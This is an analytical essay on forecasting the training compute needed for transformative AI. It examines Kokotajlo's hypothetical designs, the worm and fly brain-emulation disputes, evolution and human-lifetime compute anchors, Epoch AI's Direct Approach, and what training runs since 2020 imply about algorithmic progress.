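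Even if all five designs failed at 10^29 FLOP, designs that nobody has described might still work. Kokotajlo's list is also a poor guide to what people would try with less compute, because he chose the designs for a world in which compute was nearly free, so he had little reason to make them efficient.

A failure matters more when its cause would affect other routes. If Crystal Nights fails because it has to run too many brains, OmegaStar is no less likely to work. But if it fails because selecting creatures that solve puzzles produces creatures that can do nothing else, OmegaStar and Amp are less likely to work too, since both are meant to develop more general abilities by training on tasks that are easy to score.

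### The worm test

Developers can also try a method on a smaller problem. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, proposed such a test for Neuromorph, using the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. He imagined simulating each worm brain for a day and running 100 generations of 100 brains:

302 neurons × 86,400 seconds × (1.2 × 10^6 FLOP per second) × 10,000 brains ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP

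That would have cost about $3. Shah asked why, if Neuromorph had a good chance of working, nobody had uploaded a worm. His question is especially relevant here because 10,000 is also the number of human brains that Neuromorph could simulate with 10^29 FLOP. Even at its original size of 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, the search would need only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP if each brain were a worm's and were simulated for a day. That is about as much compute as was used to train GPT-3.

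Kokotajlo replied that Neuromorph only had to produce a brain that did something useful, not upload anyone. He wasn't sure anyone had tried a massive search for such a brain with worms. Researchers who wanted to understand worms would have little use for an artificial brain that merely behaved like one.

He also argued that worms are harder to simulate per neuron than humans. Every worm has the same 302 neurons with the same connections, so its genes could give each neuron its own instructions. Humans have far too many neurons for that, so their genes must work by more general rules.

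Shah found this possible but not persuasive, and pointed out that even a search 100 times harder would cost only $300. He said that projects like this have many details, some of which turn out to be very difficult, and that people find out which ones only by trying, so his doubts didn't depend on any particular obstacle. Kokotajlo still thought Neuromorph was more likely than not to outperform ordinary networks of the same size, but said he was becoming less confident.

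The worm project's failure is weaker evidence against Neuromorph if the project was likely to fail even if Neuromorph works. Suppose two readers start by giving Neuromorph a 50% chance of working, and both think the worm project would fail 95% of the time if Neuromorph doesn't work. The first accepts Kokotajlo's argument about genes and thinks the project would fail 80% of the time even if Neuromorph does work, so the failure lowers this reader's estimate for Neuromorph to 46%. The second thinks the project would fail only 30% of the time if Neuromorph works, so the failure lowers this reader's estimate to 24%.

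Researchers had tried something similar to Shah's search. The post *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* explains that biologists have known since 1986 how the worm's 302 neurons connect, but couldn't measure the strengths of those connections in real worms. In 2005, Suzuki and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best candidates, to find values that produced a somewhat realistic worm. Asterisk's *We can must and will simulate nematode brains* describes similar early work, in which researchers fitted values that made a simulated worm respond to a poke as a real one would. Kokotajlo thought the 2005 result might count as a success for his purposes, depending on how wormlike the behaviour was. It isn't an upload, because values that produce the right behaviour may differ from those in a real worm.

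### A worm's brain in a fly's body

The same dispute arose again in 2026, over fruit flies. In March, the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video. The post *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* describes the virtual fly walking around a sandpit in search of banana and sometimes stopping to groom itself. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon had combined a model of the fly's body, part of its visual system and its connectome, the map of the connections between its neurons. It joined these parts using deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding it for good results.

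Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that such a video proves little. They gave a simulated fly body the brain of a worm. Random connections carried the body's 148 sensor signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, and a separate neural network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. They trained only this network, rewarding it for imitating recordings of real flies. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although a worm has no legs and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons.

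Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, since all the learning took place in the network that controlled the legs, but they don't report trying it. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, told The Transmitter that the same might be true of Eon's fly, and that nobody could tell because the company hadn't published its methods. Eon's head of engineering conceded that the fly was "not a full blown copy". Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for agreed criteria for success, so that a convincing animation can't be accepted as evidence.

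These results support the distinction Kokotajlo drew in his reply to Shah. Optimisation can produce realistic behaviour from a brain model that is completely wrong, so Neuromorph wouldn't need an accurate scan to produce something that works. But if the behaviour comes entirely from training, the scan adds nothing, and Neuromorph becomes an inefficient way of training an ordinary neural network. Its chance of success would then depend on the same things as OmegaStar's, so it would hardly count as a separate route.

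Walking is also unusually easy to train, because recordings of real flies provide the correct movement at every moment. Neither project shows that a search could find a brain that can do research.

### An Amp the size of GPT-3

The GPT-3-sized Amp that nostalgebraist proposed had 1,600 bureaucracies, 1,600 generations and 10,000 calls per run. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so it takes about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a token. If each call used one token, the search would take 9 × 10^21 FLOP and cost about $90,000 at Cotra's price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar. At 1,000 tokens per call, the search would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost 30 times as much as training GPT-3, and cost about $90 million.

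This partly answers nostalgebraist's question about why nobody had done it. A realistic version would have cost far more than the model. But developers could have spent about $900,000 to run 160 bureaucracies for 160 generations and see whether later generations did better. A graph of performance against search size would have helped supply the relationship that Kokotajlo's description lacked.

A failure would have been harder to interpret, because a bureaucracy depends on the reliability of its parts. Suppose a task takes 20 calls, which must all be right. If each call is right 80% of the time, the bureaucracy succeeds about 1% of the time, but if each is right 99% of the time, it succeeds 82% of the time. So a search using GPT-3 might find nothing useful even if the same search would succeed with a better model.

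### Language models that search for programs

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, runs a search similar to Amp's, but with better models. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A person provides instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. The system picks programs from a database, prompts language models to change them, runs and scores the results, and adds the best correct ones to the database. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that the method relies on abilities the models already have, without training them on the problem.

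AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on work from 1969. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) tested it on 67 math problems, and it matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on several. The researchers mostly had it evolve programs that search for an answer, instead of the answer itself. The language model, which takes a lot of compute to run, only had to design the search, and the resulting program could then run many times with little compute. Amp calls its language model at every step, so replacing some of those calls with ordinary code could save a great deal of compute.

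Other groups have built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. *The Little Scientist* (2026) notes that one open-source version, CodeEvolve, reportedly matches or beats AlphaEvolve on 5 of 9 problems, so the method doesn't depend on DeepMind's own software.

But more search doesn't always help. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that a shortage of good ideas can hold back this kind of evolution in broader scientific fields. Its system, DeepEvolve, does research before writing code and improved on evolution alone. *The Little Scientist* uses an agent that predicts why a change should help and then studies where it failed. Evolution can test many candidates at once, but this agent needs each result before choosing its next step, so it would be harder to speed up with a trillion times more compute. If such methods keep working better than evolution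 alone, Amp's 50,000 generations may be neither necessary nor especially useful.

In AlphaEvolve, people design the search and the language model only suggests candidates. *AgentDiscover* (2026) gives an agent control of the whole search and leaves only the scoring to a separate program. It also describes two systems that are closer to Amp's bureaucracies. In Meta-Harness, a coding agent reads earlier versions of the software around a language model and their scores, then chooses what to change next. SICA repeatedly edits its own coding scaffold. Both systems improve the software around a model without changing the model, which is what Amp's evolutionary search was supposed to do.

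These systems make Amp's method much more credible than it was in 2021, and they needed far less than 10^35 FLOP. But their developers used models trained with methods that nobody had in 2020, so the results are better evidence that the route works than of how much compute it would have needed with 2020 methods. The developers also had evaluators that could check results quickly, as a computer can check a matrix multiplication, but finding out whether one bureaucracy runs a laboratory better than another might require letting both run one for a year.

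The same limitation applies to Skunkworks. A language model can suggest sensible changes to a design, which should reduce the number of candidates that engineers have to test. But a simulation of sloshing propellant is unreliable because it lacks measurements that the language model can't supply.

### Agents that play many games

OmegaStar most closely resembles SIMA 2, an agent that Google DeepMind announced in November 2025. It follows instructions in three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind tested SIMA 2 in games it hadn't trained on and reported that it performed significantly better than the first SIMA, from 2024. It still had trouble with long, multi-step tasks.

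SIMA 2 shows that skills can transfer between games without 30,000 games or a network the size of a human brain. That is encouraging for a version of OmegaStar that uses less compute, but OmegaStar trains on games first and internet text later. SIMA 2 starts with Gemini, a model already trained on a huge amount of text, and then learns to play partly by imitating people. Its success in a new game may therefore come more from training on text than from practice on other games.

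SIMA 2 also provides little evidence about transfer from games to other work, which OmegaStar would need to be transformative. A useful experiment would be to train one of two copies of a language model on hundreds of games, then compare both copies on programming, laboratory planning or running a business.

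## Upper bounds from evolution, the brain and scaling laws

Kokotajlo uses designs to argue that some amount of compute would be enough. Other forecasters argue this from the history of animal life, the growth of a single human brain, or the measured improvement of language models. Their figures range from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, partly because they aren't all upper bounds on the same quantity.

### Repeating evolution

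Cotra got her evolution anchor by adding up the computation in all animal brains. Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt set out the three rough numbers behind it in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. The first neurons appeared about a billion years ago, which Cotra rounds to 10^16 seconds. She assumes that the average ancestor did about as much computation as a nematode worm, 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time.

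10^21 creatures × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The case for treating this as a bound is that natural selection has no foresight, so researchers should be able to search at least as efficiently. If they can, 10^41 FLOP is enough and T is at most 18.

The sum covers only the computation in animals' brains. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, pointed out that rerunning evolution would also need an environment, bodies to connect the animals' brains to it, and a range of possible brains to search. Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates of the extra compute. The lowest is too small to affect the total, and the highest is 10^60 FLOP, for a molecular simulation of the whole Earth.

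The total depends on how detailed the simulated world has to be. If simulating a worm's surroundings took no more compute than simulating its brain, the total would at most double. If the surroundings took 10^11 FLOP/s per worm, the output of a modest graphics card, the total would be 10^48 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world that could still produce intelligence, and made little progress. They also noticed that an estimate for a simplified world would no longer be based on what evolution did, which was the anchor's appeal.

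Evolution may also have been lucky. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that observers can only find themselves where evolution produced observers. Suppose it does so on one in a million planets that have animals. Every species that estimates the compute its own evolution took lives on one of those planets, and may well arrive at a figure like 10^41 FLOP. But a developer rerunning the process would need a million runs on average, or 10^47 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt's review lists a correction of up to six OOMs for this effect, credited to the forecaster Ege Erdil.

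In the terms used for the five designs, our own existence has a likelihood ratio of 1 between "evolution usually succeeds" and "evolution almost never succeeds", because anyone asking the question will have evolved. Some philosophers reject this because they accept the self-indication assumption, under which our existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Easy evolution would have produced a million times as many observers, so the assumption would cancel the selection effect. But it would also favour any other theory that predicts more observers, however extravagant.

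Shulman and Bostrom get firmer evidence from other animals. Octopuses and crows also solve problems, although their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. People would be here to ask the question even if octopuses had never become clever, so the selection effect doesn't explain octopus intelligence. Octopus intelligence therefore suggests that the path from simple animals to clever ones wasn't a fluke. This evidence doesn't apply to anything that happened before the common ancestor, or to the last step to human abilities, which only one lineage took.

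Ahuja and Schmidt also tried using an energy budget instead of a count of worms. Erdil had estimated 10^45 FLOP by converting the energy Earth receives from the Sun into computation at the Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information. No animal is that efficient, so Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the FLOP per joule of a human brain, which gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and of a whole human body, which gave 2 × 10^40 FLOP.

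These results look slightly tighter than Cotra's, but they don't follow from the method as described. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or 5 × 10^33 joules in a billion years. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, so all that sunlight could power nearly 3 × 10^47 FLOP. The published figures imply only 1 or 2 × 10^27 joules, which Earth receives in a few centuries. Either the calculation leaves out almost all the sunlight for a reason that the summary doesn't give, or it contains a mistake. Ahuja and Schmidt posted it as an unpolished draft and warned that they might not have checked every fact. Even a correct version would limit only how much computation evolution did. It wouldn't include the compute needed to simulate the environment or allow for the possibility that evolution was lucky.

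Even a firm bound at 10^41 FLOP would only slightly change the probability that 10^29 is enough. Cotra already put the probability that the evolution anchor's compute is enough at about 90%. Raising that to 100% and renormalising would multiply every lower probability by 1.11, so a reader with F(6) at 15% would move to 17%. Karnofsky calls the anchor "very conservative" because machine learning progresses much faster than the trial and error of natural selection. That is probably right, but deriving a lower threshold from it requires an estimate of how much faster, and Crystal Nights left most of its million-fold reduction unexplained.

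### One human lifetime

Evolution's search ended with a brain that learns quickly. The estimate that it performs 10^15 FLOP/s assumes, as Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* explains, about 10^15 synapses that each receive one signal a second, at one FLOP per signal. A person of 32 has lived for about 10^9 seconds:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The total of 10^24 FLOP is one order of magnitude above 10^23 and about three times what it took to train GPT-3. If the estimate for the brain is about right, every adult scientist is evidence that some learning process can succeed with that much compute.

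T could still be more than 1, because it concerns the methods of 2020, and nobody in 2020 knew how the brain learns. A baby also starts with wiring, drives and learning rules supplied by evolution, rather than with a random network, and the lifetime figure leaves out the compute it took to find them. When a commenter on Karnofsky's work argued that people need little data, another replied that the brain comes "highly optimized out of the box at birth".

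Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is four OOMs higher, at 10^28. Epoch AI's summary starts from about 10^27 instead of the plain product, and gives two reasons for thinking even that is too low. Machines are often much less efficient than their natural counterparts, and Cotra's market argument counts against a threshold so close to AlphaStar's training run. The 10^28 is therefore a judgement about how far human engineers will fall short of the brain, which facts about the brain can't settle.

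Steven Byrnes takes the lifetime figure more seriously than Cotra does. He expects that researchers could work out how the brain learns and write their own version. If each of the 10 to 100 training runs he guesses they would need took 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, only two to three OOMs above the largest runs of 2020. The market argument is weak against his view, because no firm could have bought a training run for an algorithm that nobody had. But his forecast therefore depends on when researchers discover that algorithm. The human genome contains only about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, so the algorithm's description must be fairly short, but it could still take decades to find.

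Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, goes further. In a dialogue he published in 2021, he was very confident that someone who knew what they were doing could build a mind as capable as a person's with less computation than the brain uses. His reasons were about the brain's hardware and its history:

- A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do everything with huge numbers of slow steps in parallel. A fast serial computer can imitate a parallel one, but in general the reverse doesn't work.
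- He put the brain's energy use at about half a million times the theoretical minimum. Neurons are far older than general intelligence, so he thought it very unlikely that evolution had made the newer "software" even 1% efficient.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he wouldn't bet on AI software over 100 times as efficient as the brain if transformative AI came in the next few decades, whatever might be possible in principle. A commenter also disputed the biology and thought Yudkowsky's specific claims about inefficiency were wrong or at least contestable. Yudkowsky's second point is weaker than his first, since wasting energy isn't the same as wasting computation. The first is sound, but it shows only that designs that need less compute exist, and Yudkowsky himself didn't think it could be used to predict when they would be found.

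His example was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in the early 2000s, but nobody had human-level AI by 2010. Moravec had counted only the compute needed to *run* a brain, so Cotra could object that he left out training. But his forecast also assumed that researchers with enough compute would soon work out how to use it, and anyone who treats 10^24 FLOP as the threshold makes the same assumption.

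### Writing that passes for a person's

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which doesn't rely on biology. It estimates how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing a judge couldn't distinguish from a human expert's over a long passage. They reasoned that a model whose scientific papers were indistinguishable from a scientist's could probably automate enough research to be transformative.

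The calculation uses a scaling law, a formula fitted to the prediction errors of real language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error per token, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can know exactly what a person will write next. The other two terms are the model's additional error, which shrinks as N and D grow. Epoch AI takes central values of 306 for A, 411 for B, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

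The difference L − E also determines how quickly a judge can catch the model. An ideal judge would compare how probable each token is if a person wrote it with how probable it is if the model did. On human text, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a human author grows by L − E per token on average. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. Real judges are slower than the ideal one by some factor s, so the number of tokens they need is roughly:

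K = 2.2 × s / (L − E)

The model has to halve L − E to pass for human over twice as many tokens. One internal poll at Epoch AI estimated s at about 53, and another estimated K for a transformative task at between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with 80% confidence. The table applies both formulas to the central values, assuming the usual six FLOP per parameter per token and the mix of N and D that needs the least compute. Its last column includes a later correction.

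| Passage the model must sustain | Compute needed | After Epoch AI's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens (low end of the poll) | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 5,600 tokens (an average scientific paper) | 2 × 10^30 FLOP | 6 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 21,000 tokens (middle of the poll) | 10^34 FLOP | 3 × 10^31 FLOP |
| 222,000 tokens (high end of the poll) | 5 × 10^40 FLOP | 2 × 10^36 FLOP |

The middle estimate, 10^34 FLOP, assumes 2023 methods. Epoch AI cites algorithmic progress of 0.4 OOMs a year in image recognition. At that rate, the estimate is equivalent to about 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods, the amount in Kokotajlo's scenario.

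The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the estimate is very sensitive to uncertain inputs. Compute in this formula rises with roughly the 6.5th power of K, so doubling the passage length multiplies the requirement by about 90, and the poll's range for K alone spans 13 OOMs of compute. Epoch AI calls the slowdown factor perhaps its most subjective input, since nobody has good data on how fast trained judges can spot a model's text. Lowering the exponent β by 0.05, one standard deviation in Epoch AI's model, also raises the middle estimate from 10^34 to 10^38.

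Epoch AI regards the result as an upper bound because imitating people is an indirect way to automate their work. A judge could recognise a model by its punctuation even if the model were an excellent chemist, and training it further to fix the punctuation would waste compute. Other methods might also produce good reasoning with less compute than imitation. Epoch AI thinks the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if AI developers keep using models that predict the next token.

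The opposite worry is that passing for a scientist in writing isn't enough. The same doubt applied to GPT-7's laboratory reports, and a longer passage doesn't remove it. Epoch AI also notes that the scaling law comes from models trained on internet text and may not carry over to science.

The bound also requires a lot of data. The model in the 10^34 row trains on 2 × 10^18 tokens, about seven million times as many as GPT-3. One commenter on Karnofsky's reply thought money could solve such problems, since a company spending $10 billion on a training run could employ 2,000 professionals for five years to build training environments and gather data. If they all spent that time writing, at 10,000 tokens per working day, they would produce 25 billion tokens, roughly a hundred-millionth of what the formula requires.

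In July 2023, Epoch AI changed its forecasting model to account for the approach giving an upper bound. The model now shrinks the distance in OOMs between each estimate and 10^25 FLOP to five-sevenths of its original size, which lowers the middle estimate by about 2.5 OOMs. It also adjusts separately for the training runs that had already failed to produce TAI. With later updates to its other inputs, the model's median date for TAI is 2029, though Epoch AI doesn't present this as its considered view. The five-sevenths fraction is a judgment about how far below the bound the real requirement is likely to be, rather than a result of the scaling law. Kokotajlo's readers had to make a similar judgment about how much of their extra probability to assign to 6 OOMs.

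### How much a soft upper bound tells you

Cotra and Karnofsky also describe their estimates as soft upper bounds. They are upper bounds because they assume a brute-force route to TAI, training one enormous model by trial and error, and someone may well find a cheaper route by the time a developer can afford that one. They are soft because the brute-force route might fail, or might lack data or something else besides compute. Cotra thought the first consideration could make TAI arrive earlier than she estimated and the second could make it arrive later, so she treated her distribution as a rough central estimate, even though its logic makes it look like a late one.

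Karnofsky relies on the bound more openly. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he doubts that anyone will build TAI by blind trial and error on long tasks. He expects narrow systems to spread through the economy, attracting money and producing data, until some combination of them can automate enough of science. He still uses the anchors to judge when the absence of TAI would be surprising. Under Cotra's projections, developers could afford some of the largest training runs anyone has thought TAI might need by 2060, and would have had 40 years to solve other problems. He gave TAI a 50% chance of arriving by then and about a two in three chance by 2100.

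Yudkowsky argues in a dialogue that such figures are no use for estimating the real threshold. He divides the date of TAI into three unknowns: how much compute is available, how much researchers know, and how much compute TAI requires at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but he thinks they know almost nothing about the third and can't infer it from biology, because AI will use computation differently from brains or evolution. He points out that the brain also runs on 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

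Karnofsky replied that he would be interested in watts if they behaved as computation does, with AI performance improving steadily as power use rose and AI reaching insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and if no better measure were available. He found it hard to see how the total computation done by evolution could be irrelevant, since people can presumably use computation at least as intelligently as natural selection did, but he agreed that this total would make a poor median. Yudkowsky put the total at 10^43, from an estimate he remembered seeing in about 2006.

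Another commenter thought this missed the point, because human research and evolution search so differently that the compute one needs may not help predict the compute the other needs. The commenter accepted that a full simulation of evolution would give an upper bound, but thought it would take too much compute to matter for dates. Karnofsky answered that the difference between the two processes isn't by itself a reason to expect human research to need more compute than evolution. That is enough to defend the bound, but the commenter is still right that it gives no way to estimate how far below the bound the actual requirement lies.

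Yudkowsky's more damaging objection is that the brute-force route may not work at all. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. In that case, Cotra's neural network anchors wouldn't provide an upper bound. Karnofsky accepted that the exact GPT design might fall short, but thought something fairly similar was a strong contender. He called a slightly modified version of the assumption "tentative and probably true", in response to Yudkowsky's description of the original as tentative and probably false.

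The history of AI gives Yudkowsky some support. He argued that if progress in algorithms merely halves the compute requirement every two or three years, someone using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with 8 to 16 times as much compute. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers had barely begun to learn how to train networks with many layers. New methods can do things that older ones couldn't do with any realistic amount of compute.

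In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that he can't call Cotra's estimate predictably too high while denying that it is even a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection has some merit. He restates his view as two separate claims, that the biological estimate gives very little information about when AI will arrive and that he expects AI sooner for other reasons.

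Karnofsky's position is easier to defend if we specify which year's methods the threshold assumes. T, the threshold with 2020 methods, could be enormous, or infinite if those methods never lead to TAI, while the threshold with 2035 methods could be quite low. Someone who believes this should give a low F(12) and still expect TAI fairly soon. Karnofsky's dates can be right if either the old methods work or better ones are found in time, so he doesn't need to be confident about T. Kokotajlo does, because he argues from F(12) to F(6) with the methods held fixed.

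Yudkowsky made a similar argument for early dates, that either deep learning would produce results quickly or people would find something better before the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that, as of 2026, the first has happened and no new paradigm has appeared, although it counts the 2024 move to models that use more compute to work out each answer as a smaller break in the trend.

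## What training runs since 2020 show about lower levels

When Kokotajlo and his reviewers argued about 6 OOMs in 2021, the largest training runs had used a little more than 10^23 FLOP. Developers have since used over a thousand times as much, with better methods, and the world economy still isn't growing by 30% a year. Their results are the closest thing we have to a test showing that a given amount of compute is too small for transformative AI.

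### When a failed run is informative

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and the world carries on as before. T could still be 2 or less. The company may have used the compute badly, whereas T is the minimum over every way of using it. The model may be capable of more than it has shown, because nobody has built the right software around it. Or it may already be capable enough, but the offices and laboratories that would use it haven't had time to change.

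We can turn these explanations into a likelihood. If T is 2 or less, we might assign a 50% chance that some company used 10^25 FLOP well enough, an 80% chance that people then found out what the model could do, and an 80% chance that the effects were visible by the time we looked. Multiplying these gives a 32% chance of seeing TAI, which leaves a 68% chance of seeing nothing even though the compute was enough. Someone who began with a 10% probability that T was at most 2 should therefore lower it only to 7%.

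Repeated attempts make all three excuses less plausible. Cotra's market argument about AlphaStar relied on this, since many firms could have afforded a run of that size. According to Epoch AI, she also raised the genome anchor, partly because nobody had yet developed transformative AI.

The market argument has become stronger for 10^23 FLOP, because many more firms can now afford that much compute and have had years to experiment with it. It is weaker for the largest runs, because only a few companies can pay for one and each gets few attempts.

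### Counting failures

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast in 2021 largely from the fact that AI developers had not yet succeeded. He called his starting points semi-informative priors, because they drew on general facts about AI research, such as when it began and how fast its inputs were growing, and set aside what current systems could do. He treated the field as a series of trials with an unknown chance of success, so that every failure lowers the estimate of that chance. In a simple version, the probability that the next trial succeeds after n failures is:

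1 / (m + n)

Here 1/m is the probability that the first trial succeeds. A trial could be a year of research, but in one version Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the compute of the largest run so far. Going from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP then takes as many trials as going from 10^28 to 10^29, which fits with counting T in OOMs.

For example, if each trial is a whole OOM and m is 10, the chance of success somewhere in the first six OOMs is 40%. After six failures, the chance of success in the next OOM is about 6%, down from 10% for the first, and the chance of success somewhere in the next six is 29%.

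By contrast, Anna, the invented reader from the earlier example, would put 74% on thresholds of 7 to 12 OOMs if she learned for certain that 6 OOMs was not enough. Before learning this, she had 24% on thresholds of at most 6 OOMs, 56% on 7 to 12 and 20% above 12.

Both forecasters remove the failed levels and renormalise. Their forecasts differ because Davidson's kind of prior puts the most probability on the earliest trials and less on each later one, while Anna's five designs give her a reason to expect a threshold between 7 and 12. Davidson's method is a useful check on people who always expect success in the next stretch. But it ignores how much AI systems have improved, and most of the dispute about recent runs is about that improvement.

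### How far developers have moved

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, half an OOM above the 10^23 baseline for T. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP by outside estimates. That is 3.2 OOMs more than GPT-3, or +3.7 relative to the baseline.

The most capable model doesn't always come from the largest training run. Estimates for GPT-5, which OpenAI also released in 2025, are near 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over twice the estimate for GPT-4 but less than that for GPT-4.5. Spending on compute has kept rising since then. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But a company's total compute spending also covers experiments and serving customers, so it doesn't measure the size of any single run.

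Grok 4's physical compute understates how far training runs have advanced since 2020, because its developers used better methods than were available then. The relevant quantity is effective compute, which accounts for both. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3x to 60x a year, which compounds over five years to anywhere from about 240x to 780 million x.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over five years | Grok 4's effective compute, in OOMs above 10^23 |
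|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.4 OOMs | 6.1 |
| 6x | 3.9 OOMs | 7.6 |
| 16x | 6.0 OOMs | 9.7 |
| 60x | 8.9 OOMs | 12.6 |

Assuming the lowest rate, developers had by 2025 reached the level that Kokotajlo and his critics argued about. If physical compute and algorithms have kept improving at about the same pace, the largest run of late 2026 would be near +7.5. Assuming the highest rate, developers have already passed the level of his thought experiment.

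### Why the rates disagree

The 3x rate comes from language models and measures how much less compute they need to predict text equally well. The 6x rate uses scores on many benchmarks, which also reflect the training that developers add after a model has learned to predict text. The 16x and 60x rates measure what forecasters call catch-up progress, which is how quickly compute falls for the model that uses the least compute to match an earlier model's score. These two rates depend heavily on which models and scores the forecaster includes.

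Catch-up progress is a poor guide to Grok 4's effective compute. A small model can learn from a larger model's outputs, and the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Developers may also tune a model for the tests. Developers trying to build the world's most capable model for the first time can't reduce the compute they need in either of these ways.

The 60x rate also implies that developers in 2020 would have needed 4 × 10^35 FLOP to match Grok 4, which is more than the Compute Fairy gave them. Anyone who accepts that rate and still thinks Kokotajlo's designs would be transformative must believe either that TAI could be less capable than Grok 4 or that his designs were far better than anything 2020 methods would normally produce.

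*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that measured rates of progress also depend on task difficulty, differing by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones.

An improvement can also help a large model more than a small one. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their tests of the main innovations on small models explained less than a factor of 10, and they credited other innovations with less than another factor of 10. Much of the remaining gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run.

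This doesn't by itself lower Grok 4's effective compute, since a model that large gets the full advantage. But the transformer dates from 2017, so the methods of 2020 already included it and would have gained its growing advantage with more physical compute. If a rate measured from 2012 includes that gain, applying it to the years after 2020 counts the gain twice. At 2x a year instead of 3x, Grok 4 would be at +5.2, and the 2025 runs would not have tested a threshold of 6.

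The gains from some new methods may not be equivalent to any amount of extra compute. Since 2024, developers have trained models to work through long chains of reasoning, mostly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. One LessWrong commenter estimated that this training is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than ordinary training on text. If so, each FLOP spent on it should count for much less than a FLOP spent on ordinary training, except where it teaches something that text doesn't. No compute multiplier would capture that exception, just as extra compute would not have let the programmers of 2006 match AlphaGo.

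### Why Cotra's dates were late

The same uncertainty about algorithms explains most of the error in Cotra's forecast. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander uses John Crox's 2025 comparison of expected and actual growth. Cotra expected effective compute to grow by 3.6x a year, and so did Davidson in a 2023 model that added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. It actually grew by about 10.7x a year. Physical compute contributed 3.6x, which matches Cotra's forecast for effective compute only by coincidence, and algorithms contributed 3x. Over five years, the expected growth comes to 2.8 orders of magnitude and the measured growth to 5.1.

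Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the measured figure was 200%. Her main source found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She slowed this to a halving every two to three years because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative task that no model has yet performed. She said that she had spent less time on this than on any other main component and that some readers would want to adjust it the other way. Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that progress would be faster. He also noted that Cotra's use of single values for such trends, instead of ranges, made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely.

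Cotra's forecast combined an estimate of the threshold, T, with an estimate of how fast developers would approach it. She got the speed wrong, but none of this shows that T is lower than she thought. At 10.7x growth a year, developers would go from GPT-3's level to +12 in about 11 years. So a forecaster could keep Cotra's median threshold and still expect TAI around 2031 if growth continued at that rate.

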